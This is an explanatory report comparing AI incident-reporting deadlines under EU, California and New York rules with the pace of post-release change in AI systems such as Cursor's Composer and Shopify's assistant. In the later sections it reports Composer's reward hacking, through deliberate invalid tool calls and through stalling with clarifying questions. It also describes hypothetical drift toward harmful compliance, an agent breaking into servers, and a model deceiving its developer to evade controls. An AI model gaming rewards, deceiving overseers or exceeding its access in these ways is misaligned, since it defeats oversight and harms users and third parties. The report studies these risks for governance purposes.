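# AI incident reporting deadlines compared with the speed of post-release capability change

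## What changes in an AI system after release, and what is an incident report for?

AI incident reporting is the practice of notifying a public authority that an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. Aviation, nuclear power and healthcare have similar schemes, and the European Union and California have created their own for AI developers, with deadlines that range from hours to days. These deadlines raise a question of timing because an AI product, unlike a batch of pills, can change while the report is being prepared. Its developer may retrain it or connect it to new software, or the product may save notes from its work and use them later.

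### The parts of a deployed system

Suppose one developer sells a coding assistant to several hundred firms. The product is built around a model, a trained network that turns inputs (a programmer's request, existing source code) into outputs (new code, an explanation). Training sets the model's weights, which are the numbers inside it, and further training changes them.

A model on its own only produces outputs. To fix a bug in a real project, it needs a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model instructions and tools and runs it in repeated steps, such as reading the files, editing one, running the tests and trying again. Many assistants also have a memory store, where the system saves notes, records or reusable skills in one session for use in later ones. One firm's store might contain a note that its billing code breaks under the newest version of some library. The model, scaffold,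 memory store and settings together make up the system that the firms use.

### How a system changes after release

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways a system can learn after release by where the learning is stored and how long it lasts. The scale starts with a frozen system, which carries nothing over between requests, and has three levels above that. The table applies the scale to the coding assistant and adds a last row for changes the developer makes deliberately.

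| Kind of change | What changes | How long it lasts | In the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | – | Every request meets the same system |
| Learning within a session | The text the model has in view | Until the session ends | A programmer's correction shapes the answers for the rest of the session |
| Learning through a store | The memory store; the weights stay fixed | Across sessions | The assistant saves the correction as a note and reads it next week |
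| Learning through the weights | The weights, or the system's own architecture | Across sessions | Accepted and rejected suggestions alter the weights |
| Developer's update | Weights, scaffold or settings | Until the next update | The developer ships a new model version, or adds a web browser to the tools |

After turn $t$ of session $s$, an AI system has an internal state $z_{s,t}$, which can include earlier inputs and outputs, stored notes and the weights. Its answer to an input $x$ is drawn at random from a distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. In a frozen system, the state stays at its starting value $z_{0,0}$, so answers to the same question always come from the same distribution, no matter who asks or when. In a system that learns, the state changes, so the same question may have a different distribution of answers on Thursday than it had on Monday.

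Pacchiardi and colleagues describe learning within a session and through memory as already in wide use, and learning through changes to the weights as a subject of research. An assistant can combine all three, adapting to a conversation while it reads old notes and runs on weights that were updated overnight.

This definition of continual learning excludes new version releases and user-initiated fine-tuning (extra training on a chosen set of examples) because they are one-off acts rather than continuous, autonomous adaptation. The exclusion makes sense for the problem of testing a system that keeps changing, since a developer can test a new version before releasing it. It makes less sense for incident reporting. An official who reads a report about the March version of the assistant when the April version is already running has the same difficulty whether the assistant learned on its own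 or an engineer updated it.

Both storage-based and weight-based learning can happen separately for each user or centrally for everyone. If each firm's assistant keeps its own notes, the developer soon has several hundred diverging systems under one product name, and a fault at one firm may not exist at any other. If all the firms share a store or a set of weights, an error learned from one firm can spread to the rest.

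Some changes are also much easier to undo than others. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay built around an imaginary coding assistant named CodeBot, contrasts changes to a model's weights with changes to the documents it looks up. Someone can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. A developer that kept an earlier version of the system can roll back to it, but loses whatever useful things the system had learned since.

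### Capability and propensity

A change to an AI system can affect its capabilities, meaning what it can do, such as finding a security hole in a program. It can also affect its propensities, meaning what it tends to do, such as refusing to write an attack that exploits the hole.

The CodeBot essay gives a hypothetical case of each. In one, the assistant learns from security researchers who use it for legitimate work, and after some months it has far more knowledge of how to exploit vulnerabilities than it had when evaluators tested it. In the other, users push back on refusals. Most of them are honest developers trying to finish their work, but because the system learns from user satisfaction, it gradually learns to comply without anyone having attacked it.

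Either shift can lead to an incident without the other. An assistant that gains new attack skills may harm no one as long as it keeps refusing to use them, while one that has stopped refusing can do damage with skills it had at release. Losing capability can also be dangerous. The European Commission's draft guidance on incident reporting lists a significant drop in accuracy as an example of an incident or malfunction.

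The evidence Pacchiardi and colleagues cite for changes that persist beyond a session comes mostly from deliberate training. In one case, rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" conversational personality also made it mention goblins more often. In a more serious case, fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produced misaligned behaviour in much broader contexts. These results show that training aimed at one propensity can change others, but not how often ordinary use of a learning assistant would do the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues claim only that such drift from ordinary use is plausible.

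Pacchiardi and colleagues call tools and permissions "affordances" and distinguish them from capabilities, because they belong to the setting in which the system runs. But a change in affordances can matter as much as a change in capabilities. If the coding assistant is given permission to push its changes to a firm's live payment service, a mistake that used to fail a test can now stop customers from paying, even though the model's weights and tendencies are the same.

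### Why testing before release leaves a gap

A government institute or outside evaluator that tests a model before release receives it from the developer, runs a set of tests, and reports on the model's capabilities and risks. The developer then decides whether to release the model. The report is informative about the product only to the extent that the released model matches the one tested. A report on a frozen model stays valid until the next version, but the evaluation of a learning system has what the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls a half-life, because it becomes less informative as the system changes.

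Pacchiardi and colleagues consider testing again after every change ideal, but infeasible where changes are frequent and differ from user to user. Automatic monitors are a partial alternative. A filter that looks for dangerous requests can run continuously, but its developer tuned it on the version of the system that was released. It may raise false alarms about requests that the system has since learned to handle properly, and miss a failure that did not exist at release.

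An AI system can cause unexpected harm even if it does not change after release. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, draw on normal accident theory, which holds that severe accidents are inevitable over time in sufficiently complex systems. They add that people use general-purpose AI in so many fields that its harms can take a very wide range of forms. A coding assistant that never changed could still cause an accident that no tester had imagined. Learning and updates widen the gap between what testing covered and what can happen in use, and incident reporting is one of the few tools that address what testing missed.

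### The three sets of rules

Three sets of rules matter most here.

Article 73 of the **EU AI Act**, the European Union's general law on AI, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). "High-risk" is a legal category that includes many uses in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

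**The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice** is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a way for model providers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), covers only the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", and commits their providers to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

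**SB 53**, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the statute, lists four kinds of incident. The first three are tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

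An ordinary coding assistant probably isn't a high-risk system under Article 73 unless a firm uses it for one of the listed purposes, so the Code and SB 53 are more directly relevant. Both attach their duties to the model, but the Code also takes some account of the scaffold. Its glossary counts versions with access to different tools as versions of the same model, and signatories accept that a risk assessment should consider the surrounding software as far as they can reasonably foresee it.

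EU and California lawmakers wrote these laws with change after release in mind. Recital 155, in the preamble to the AI Act, calls monitoring after release "key" to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to "learn" once they are on the market, and it introduces the duty to report serious incidents "in this context". California's legislature found that timely reports would let the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public.

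### What the reports are meant to do

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, released for consultation in September 2025, gives several aims for incident reporting: to warn authorities early of harmful patterns, let them order corrective measures in time, hold providers accountable for the safety of their products, and give the public more reason to trust the technology. Wei and Heim add the aim that safety engineers usually put first, which is to learn from past incidents and improve processes so that the same harm doesn't happen again.

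Wei and Heim examined nine safety-critical industries and conclude that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two aims call for opposite designs. People report their own mistakes freely if they face no penalty, but a regulator that can fine them gives them a reason to keep quiet. The Code partly addresses this problem, since its signatories recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. SB 53 leans towards helping policymakers learn. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks, so that legislators need not regulate without it or wait until harm makes the risks clear.

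Delay also affects some aims more than others. An early warning loses value each day the faulty system keeps running. Learning and accountability can wait for months, but they depend on knowing what the system was like when the harm occurred. If the coding assistant has since rewritten its notes and moved to a new model, investigators may be unable to reproduce the failure. Samwald and colleagues, who drafted the Code, warn that the relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the developer learns of an incident, and conclude that developers must keep records beforehand. The fullest record would be a snapshot, a saved copy of the system's exact state at one moment, including its weights, memory store, scaffold and settings.

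### Four quantities

Comparing reporting deadlines with the pace of change takes four measurements.

- **Detection lag** is the time between the start of an incident and the moment the developer becomes aware of it.
- **Notification window** is the longest time a rule allows between becoming aware of an incident and reporting it. A developer may report sooner.
- **Response time** is the time between the arrival of a report and the first protective step that follows from it, such as an order to withdraw a feature or a warning to other firms.
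- **Update interval** is the time between one change to a deployed system and the next.

Detection, reporting and response happen one after another. If $D$ is the detection lag, $N$ the time the developer actually takes to report (at most the notification window) and $R$ the response time, the first protective step prompted by the report comes $D + N + R$ after the incident began. Dividing that sum by the update interval $U$ gives roughly the number of times the system has changed by then. In an invented example, the developer of the coding assistant takes ten days to notice a fault and five to report it, the authority takes six to act, and the assistant changes once a week. The protective step then comes after 21 days and about three changes.

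All three sets of rules limit $N$. Article 73 also limits $R$ for high-risk systems by giving the national authority seven days from receiving a report to take appropriate measures. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the reports it gets from developers, but sets no deadline. Detection lag can be far longer than any notification window, and a rule that counts from awareness doesn't limit it. A developer that notices a fault may switch off the tool responsible within the hour, before reporting it to anyone. That protects people, but it doesn't count towards response time, $R$, because it doesn't result from the report.

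An AI system rarely has a single update interval. The coding assistant's memory store might change every few minutes, its scaffold every few days and its weights every couple of months. Counting these changes doesn't measure their size, since a hundred new notes about code formatting may matter less than one new permission.

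## What are the deadlines, and when does each one start to run?

Deadlines for reporting AI incidents range from 24 hours to 15 days, depending on the rule and usually on the kind of harm. The AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use it in their work. The developer of the coding assistant is a provider, and the firms that subscribe to it are deployers.

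The table's Article 73 rows follow the text published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, which includes the EU's July 2026 amendments. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the final version of the Code, and Counsel Stack provides the reporting section of SB 53.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Incident | Latest report | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to a national authority or the AI Office | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days | Becoming aware of the incident |
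| | | Death | 10 days | Same |
| | | Any other serious incident | 15 days | Same |
| Code of Practice, Measure 9.3 | Signatory, to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| | | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| | | Death | 10 days | Same |
| | | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |
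| SB 53 | Frontier developer, to California's Office of Emergency Services | Any critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovering the incident |
| | Frontier developer, to a suitable authority such as the police | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovering that risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developer, to a state office | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Learning of the incident |

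A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms interests shared by people in several member states, such as public health. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, it is reportable only if it is also a serious incident. The draft also limits the fundamental-rights category to infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. Under California's SB 53, one kind of critical safety incident is harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

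New York's reporting window is much shorter than California's, though the two laws are otherwise similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. The bill that made those changes, covered in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), brought the Act closer to California's SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists the reporting window among the remaining differences. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the reporting duty applies to frontier developers regardless of revenue, but only for models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

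According to CIO Dive's report on the governor's announcement of the original Act, the 72 hours start when a developer learns of an incident. Later amendments may have changed the exact wording. Illinois's SB 315, also due in 2027, has a 72-hour rule. From January, a developer whose model has users in both New York and California could have to report an incident to New York 12 days before its California deadline.

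### Becoming aware, suspecting and discovering

Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident immediately after it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any event within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. For example, if a provider learns of a serious injury on the 1st of the month and finds on the 4th that its system probably caused it, the report is due on the 4th, even though the 15-day limit runs until the 16th.

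It is much less clear what counts as becoming aware, because neither Article 73 nor the draft guidance defines the phrase. The clock could plausibly start when a monitor logs something odd, when a customer complains, when support staff read that complaint up to a week later, when an engineer first suspects a problem, or when a manager confirms it, perhaps a week after that. For a company with thousands of customers, the choice of starting point could easily matter more than the difference between a 10-day and a 15-day window.

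The definition of a serious incident also makes it unclear when the 15 days start. An event counts only if an AI system's incident or malfunction led to the harm. A provider that knows about an injury, but has no idea that its system played a part, arguably isn't yet aware of a serious incident. On that reading, the 15 days start only once the provider has some evidence of the cause, and by then it may already have to report immediately. The words "in any event" suggest an earlier start, since they would add little unless the 15 days could run out before the provider had established the link.

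Under the European Commission's draft guidance, an incident or malfunction causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. Indirect causes count too, so a provider may have to report when its system misreads a medical scan and a doctor then chooses a treatment that hurts the patient. If someone dies, Article 73 lowers the threshold further, because the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship and cannot use the 10 days to confirm it first.

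Deployers will often notice a problem first. The draft guidance would give them 24 hours after identifying a serious incident to inform the provider. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer would take on the provider's duties. A firm that discovers on Monday morning that its recruitment system has been rejecting candidates by ethnicity would have to tell the provider by Tuesday morning, and might itself have to report the incident from Wednesday.

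Under Article 73, the deadline runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. This probably means that the deployer's knowledge starts the deadline running only when the deployer has taken over the duty to report. Otherwise, a provider could miss a deadline for an incident that nobody had told it about.

As written, the Code's clock starts later than Article 73's. Measure 9.3, in Zacherl's copy, counts from when signatories become aware "of the involvement of their model in the incident". If a developer reads about a hospital's computer failure on Monday but learns only on Friday that its model was involved, the clock starts on Friday. A signatory must also report if it lacks proof but suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm. The Code does not specify whether such a suspicion counts as awareness of the model's involvement.

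Signatories also commit to looking for incidents themselves, by checking police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They commit to making it easier for users and other companies to report incidents too. These steps should shorten the delay between an incident and its detection.

SB 53's deadlines run from "discovering" an incident. The reporting section published by Counsel Stack has no equivalent of the EU rules on suspected causes. A developer with a strong suspicion could therefore argue that it hasn't discovered an incident yet, and a regulator could answer that a company discovers an incident once it has the facts, whatever it calls them.

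The 24-hour rule applies only when a developer finds that a critical safety incident is about to kill or badly injure someone. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve harm that has already happened, so the rule mostly covers the danger of further injuries. A developer that sees its model is about to injure someone for the first time may have no critical safety incident to disclose, unless the model has also deceived the developer in the way the fourth kind describes.

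### After the first report

Providers can meet the EU deadlines before they understand what happened, because Article 73 allows an incomplete first report followed by a complete one. It sets no date for the complete report. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a provider that still can't tell after two days whether damage to critical infrastructure is irreversible would send an initial report anyway.

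The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not conduct any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance interprets this broadly, so alterations can include software updates and configuration changes to the components involved, as well as changes to log files that make it harder to reconstruct events. Even before an urgent rollback, the provider might have to notify the authorities, though it would not need their permission. The restriction covers only the provider's own actions. Neither Article 73 nor the draft guidance deals directly with a system that changes during the investigation because it continues to save notes or learn from users.

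The Code has the most detailed schedule. A signatory's first report covers the following, to the best of its knowledge:

- the dates of the incident and the chain of events;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the model involved and the available material on its role;
- the signatory's response, and anything it recommends that the authorities do.

The developer can submit a root cause analysis later, as well as any related patterns it found through monitoring, such as data on near misses. The analysis has to include the inputs that led to the harmful outputs, presumably including any notes the model read from a memory store, but not a snapshot of the system.

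While an incident remains unresolved, the signatory must update its report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. In Zacherl's copy, an incident is resolved when the signatory has adopted measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The Code sets no deadline for resolving an incident. A developer that resolves one 150 days after its first report would have sent at least five intermediate reports by then, and could send the final report as late as day 210.

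One report can cover several similar incidents that occur within the reporting period, as long as it meets the first incident's deadlines. Similar incidents could often follow a faulty update, since the same fault may affect many customers within a few days.

California requires much less. A report to the Office of Emergency Services must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later "may file an amended report", but SB 53 doesn't require it to. The state might therefore receive only the first account, written when the developer knew least. IRMI lists the same four items for New York, where a developer will have 72 hours to supply them.

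### The medical-device tiers

Article 73's deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days match those in Article 87 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017. Device manufacturers have 2 days to report a serious public health threat, 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, and 15 days for other serious incidents. Some of the wording is also very similar. Manufacturers must report immediately once they establish that a causal relationship exists or is reasonably possible. For the 10-day deadline, suspecting a causal relationship is enough, and the first report may be incomplete.

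The EU changed what each tier covers for AI. The two-day tier covers critical infrastructure and widespread infringements instead of public health threats. The 10-day tier covers only deaths, so a provider has 15 days to report an unexpected and severe injury that a device manufacturer would have to report within 10. The Code keeps the same tiers and adds a five-day tier for cybersecurity that neither law has.

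The match is so close that EU lawmakers very likely borrowed these numbers, but there is little documentation of why they chose them for AI. The clearest sign of borrowing is a footnote in the European Commission's draft guidance, which describes its list of serious harms to health as "inspired by" guidance on medical devices. The footnote concerns what counts as harm and doesn't explain the deadlines.

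In both laws, the length of the reporting window depends on the kind of harm, not on how often the product changes. The same 15-day window applies whether the developer updates a system every day or has left it unchanged for three years.

Medical AI mostly stays under the older rules. If a high-risk AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations.

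### What binds in December 2026

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and both of its deadlines apply now. The Office of Emergency Services may later designate a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent, and developers could then choose to follow that rule instead.

In the EU, the duty to report incidents involving the most advanced general-purpose models is also in force. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55(1)(c), which requires providers to report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The chapter containing this duty began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the AI Act's timetable. The article on fines for model providers began to apply a year later. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have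 until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to a European Commission FAQ. The EU's recent changes to the AI Act did not change the schedule for general-purpose model duties, as the National Law Review notes.

The Code sets deadlines in days for reporting "without undue delay", but they apply only to companies that sign it, and they are commitments rather than law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". Following one creates no legal presumption that a provider complies with the Act, although providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. A signatory that reports a cyberattack within the Code's five-day limit can cite the Code in its defence. A later report breaks the signatory's commitment, but it breaches Article 55 only if the delay was "undue".

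The Commission has also published a reporting template for these models. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* dates the template to 4 November 2025 and reports that its fields match the information the Code requires.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it does not yet bind anyone, because no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies. Article 73 is in Chapter IX of the AI Act, and the Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections include Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys.

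The Commission explained this effect to EU governments in December 2025, when the Omnibus was still a proposal. In slides circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), it said that duties outside the postponed sections might already apply but not yet have "practical effect". Its example was Article 86, not Article 73, but the same reasoning holds for any duty that falls only on providers or deployers of high-risk systems. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the delayed rules, which is a reasonable summary of the practical result, though the Omnibus text never postponed Article 73 itself.

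A high-risk system already on the market when the relevant new date arrives comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An update could therefore make a provider subject to Article 73 for the first time, even if the system has been in use for years. The amended provision includes no test for when a series of small updates adds up to a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

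The Omnibus also changed who will receive some reports. If one company or corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, the report will usually go to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The same applies to AI built into a very large online platform or search engine.

The Commission's guidance on Article 73 still appears to be a draft. The AI Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the draft came out only in late September. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives 7 November 2025 as the end of the consultation and 2 August 2026 as the date from which the final version was expected to apply. The 24-hour limits for deployers are therefore only a proposed interpretation, and the underlying duty is in one of the postponed sections.

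So of all the deadlines in the table, only California's are legally binding on anyone today.

### One break-in under every rule

Suppose a developer updates its coding agent on Monday 7 December 2026. On Wednesday the 9th, an agent working for a customer breaks into an outside firm's servers and copies files. The firm notices on Saturday the 12th, and on Monday the 14th it sends the developer logs that point to the agent. On Thursday the 17th, the developer's engineers match the logs to a particular session. Nobody is hurt, and the firm's services keep running.

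**The Code.** If the developer has signed the Code and the agent runs on one of its models with systemic risk, the five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches fits best. The Code expressly includes cyberattacks in that category, but the developer must still judge whether this one was serious. The report is due by the 19th if the logs made the developer aware of its model's involvement on the 14th, or by the 22nd if it became aware only when the engineers confirmed the match. The AI Office would therefore hear 10 to 13 days after the break-in. If the developer reports on the 19th and the incident remains unresolved, an update is due by 16 January.

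The Article 55 duty applies whether or not the developer has signed the Code, but only if the break-in is a "serious incident". The AI Act's list of serious harms doesn't include cyberattacks, but a break-in could still qualify because of its consequences, for example if the files contained many people's private data.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report that OpenAI filed. A developer unsure whether it must report could do so anyway, using the Code's five days as a guide.

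Under **Article 73**, no report is due today, because no system is yet legally high-risk. An ordinary coding agent would probably not be high-risk after 2027 either. Even if this agent were part of a high-risk system by then, copying files would be unlikely to count as serious harm to property. The European Commission's draft guidance requires damage that leaves the property unusable for its intended purpose, with a loss of more than 5% of its purchase price. But if the outside firm ran a power network and the agent had corrupted essential records that nobody could restore, that could be a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, which the provider would have to report within two days.

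Under SB 53, the developer would probably not have to report the break-in to California, because nobody died or was injured and the damage is far below $1 billion. It would have a critical safety incident to report only if the agent hid the break-in from the developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. If the developer discovered this on 17 December, the report would be due by 1 January 2027. The 24-hour rule wouldn't apply, since there is no imminent risk of death or serious injury.

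The 72-hour rules in New York and Illinois are not yet in force. New York's begins on 1 January. If the same break-in happened after that, the answer would probably be the same as in California, because the amended RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. In Illinois, the answer would depend on how the state's law defines a reportable incident.

The outside firm may have to report sooner than the developer. If the firm is an "essential" or "important" entity under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, and the break-in counts as a significant incident, it must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The early warning would be due on Sunday the 13th, a day before the developer hears about the break-in. But the warning would go to a national cybersecurity team or authority rather than the AI Office, and the firm might not yet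 know that the intruder was an AI agent.

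## How fast can continued training change a deployed model?

A developer can use data from users' activity to update a model's weights within hours. Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, reported in March 2026 that it could release a retrained version of its model every five hours. The leading general-purpose models appear to change less often, in separate releases days or weeks apart. But the frequency of updates is a poor measure of how much a model changes. Many quick updates may add little to what a model can do, and a single round of training on harmless data can make it much more likely to comply with harmful requests.

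### From live use to new weights

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe learning by updating a model's weights as a subject of research, but Cursor already does something close to it in its product. Engineers built the process and each training pass produces a new version, but the model learns from its users, and passes can follow one another all day.

Cursor's own model is called Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain how the company updates it with reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score, or "reward". One cycle goes like this:

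1. Software on users' computers records how they react to Composer's work.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from these interactions and converts the reactions into rewards.
3. The training code calculates how to adjust all the model's weights in light of those rewards, and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
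5. If the results are good, the new version goes live and starts producing the data for the next cycle.

The whole cycle takes about five hours at the fastest pace Cursor reports. Jackson and colleagues don't say how often the company keeps to that pace.

Developers have a technical reason to update quickly, because the training works best on data from the same version of the model being trained. With older data, Jackson and colleagues expect the training to be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. A developer that slowed its updates to give outsiders time to inspect each version would therefore get worse results.

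A live model can be updated with new training data faster than Cursor's five hours. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation model whose live service receives new weights every 10 minutes. The median time from a user's action to a live model trained on that action is 45 minutes, and the time is under an hour for 99% of actions. Recommending items is a much narrower job than running commands on a customer's computer, so a careful developer would probably want longer to test a coding agent.

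Future changes to Composer could speed up or slow down how quickly continued training changes it. Users now typically react within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, which would make feedback less frequent but more informative. They are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which could mean separate weights for each customer.

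### Shopify's daily loop

Every day, the e-commerce company Shopify retrains a model used by an assistant that answers merchants' questions about their own shops. If a merchant asks which products are nearly out of stock, for example, the assistant writes a database query, runs it and explains the result. It handles up to 2,000 requests a minute.

Shopify's rewards come from a second AI model, the "judge", which the company calibrates against scores from human experts. When the judge gives a real conversation a low score, several leading models describe what went wrong, and another component merges their criticisms into one instruction. The system then replays the conversation with that instruction added. The new attempt becomes training material if the judge approves it; otherwise, human annotators correct it.

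Training has two stages. The model first learns to imitate the repaired conversations. It then goes through a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which it writes several answers to the same request and the judge scores each one. In the standard version of GRPO, an answer with score $r_i$ has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average score in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 3, 3 and 5, the average is 3, so training makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely. Each day's training also includes the older material, to limit how much the model forgets.

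Shopify estimates that serving the assistant with a leading general-purpose model could cost $27 million a year, compared with about $1 million for its own model. In a load test, complete answers arrived about 38% sooner, but that gain came from compressing the assistant's long instructions rather than the daily training. The company also reports better quality than the leading models but gives no figure. It describes daily training but not daily releases, so merchants may not get a new model every day.

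### What Cursor's results measure

Cursor tested its loop on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions. Users got the model through "Auto", a setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them. Jackson and colleagues report that the new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response latency fell by 10.3%.

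These figures measure usefulness and speed, not dangerous capability such as skill at breaking into servers, and there is no reason to expect the two to change together. A version could become much better at finding security holes without changing how often an ordinary user keeps an edit. Jackson and colleagues also don't say how many updates or days the figures cover, so we can't calculate a gain per update.

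Jackson and colleagues' most relevant evidence for incident reporting concerns unwanted behaviour. They give two examples from Composer of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

In the first case, Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a garbled request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it would probably fail. As a simplified illustration, suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and the chance of success is $p$. A real attempt then has an expected reward of $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. An invalid call earns 0 because the example is discarded, so it beats a real attempt on hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad outcomes.

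The second behaviour was subtler. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and it learned to put off risky ones by asking the user clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Some questions are welcome, but the incentive to ask never reversed, and without a fix the editing rate would have collapsed. Cursor caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues don't say how long either behaviour lasted.

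They argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live training but also more likely to be caught, because real users object when a model doesn't do its job. This is fair for broken tool calls, but much less reassuring for a change that users like, such as the imaginary CodeBot's drift towards compliance.

### Do the leading general-purpose models train continuously?

At the start of 2026, continued training did not change deployed models. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained that a leading model's weights stay fixed after release, even if the chatbot built on it has a memory store. The forum post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* and an article in Lawfare gave the same answer.

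Two obstacles explain why. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what a neural network learned earlier. The other is cost, since a company saves money by serving many users at once from one set of weights and would lose much of that saving if each user had a separate, changing copy. But neither obstacle rules out a loop like Cursor's, which updates one shared set of weights and tests it before release. The leading developers could have adopted such a loop since then, so later evidence matters more.

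Most of that evidence comes from OpenAI, and it shows separate releases. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists an update to GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model for everyday chat, on 10 February 2026. GPT-5.3 Instant followed 21 days later, on 3 March, and was itself updated 13 days after that, on 16 March. Larger steps take longer. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* reports that GPT-6 Astra arrived in September, nearly two months after GPT-5.6 became generally available. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026. A model that learned new facts from daily use wouldn't be four months out of date at launch, although a fixed cutoff doesn't rule out smaller changes to its behaviour.

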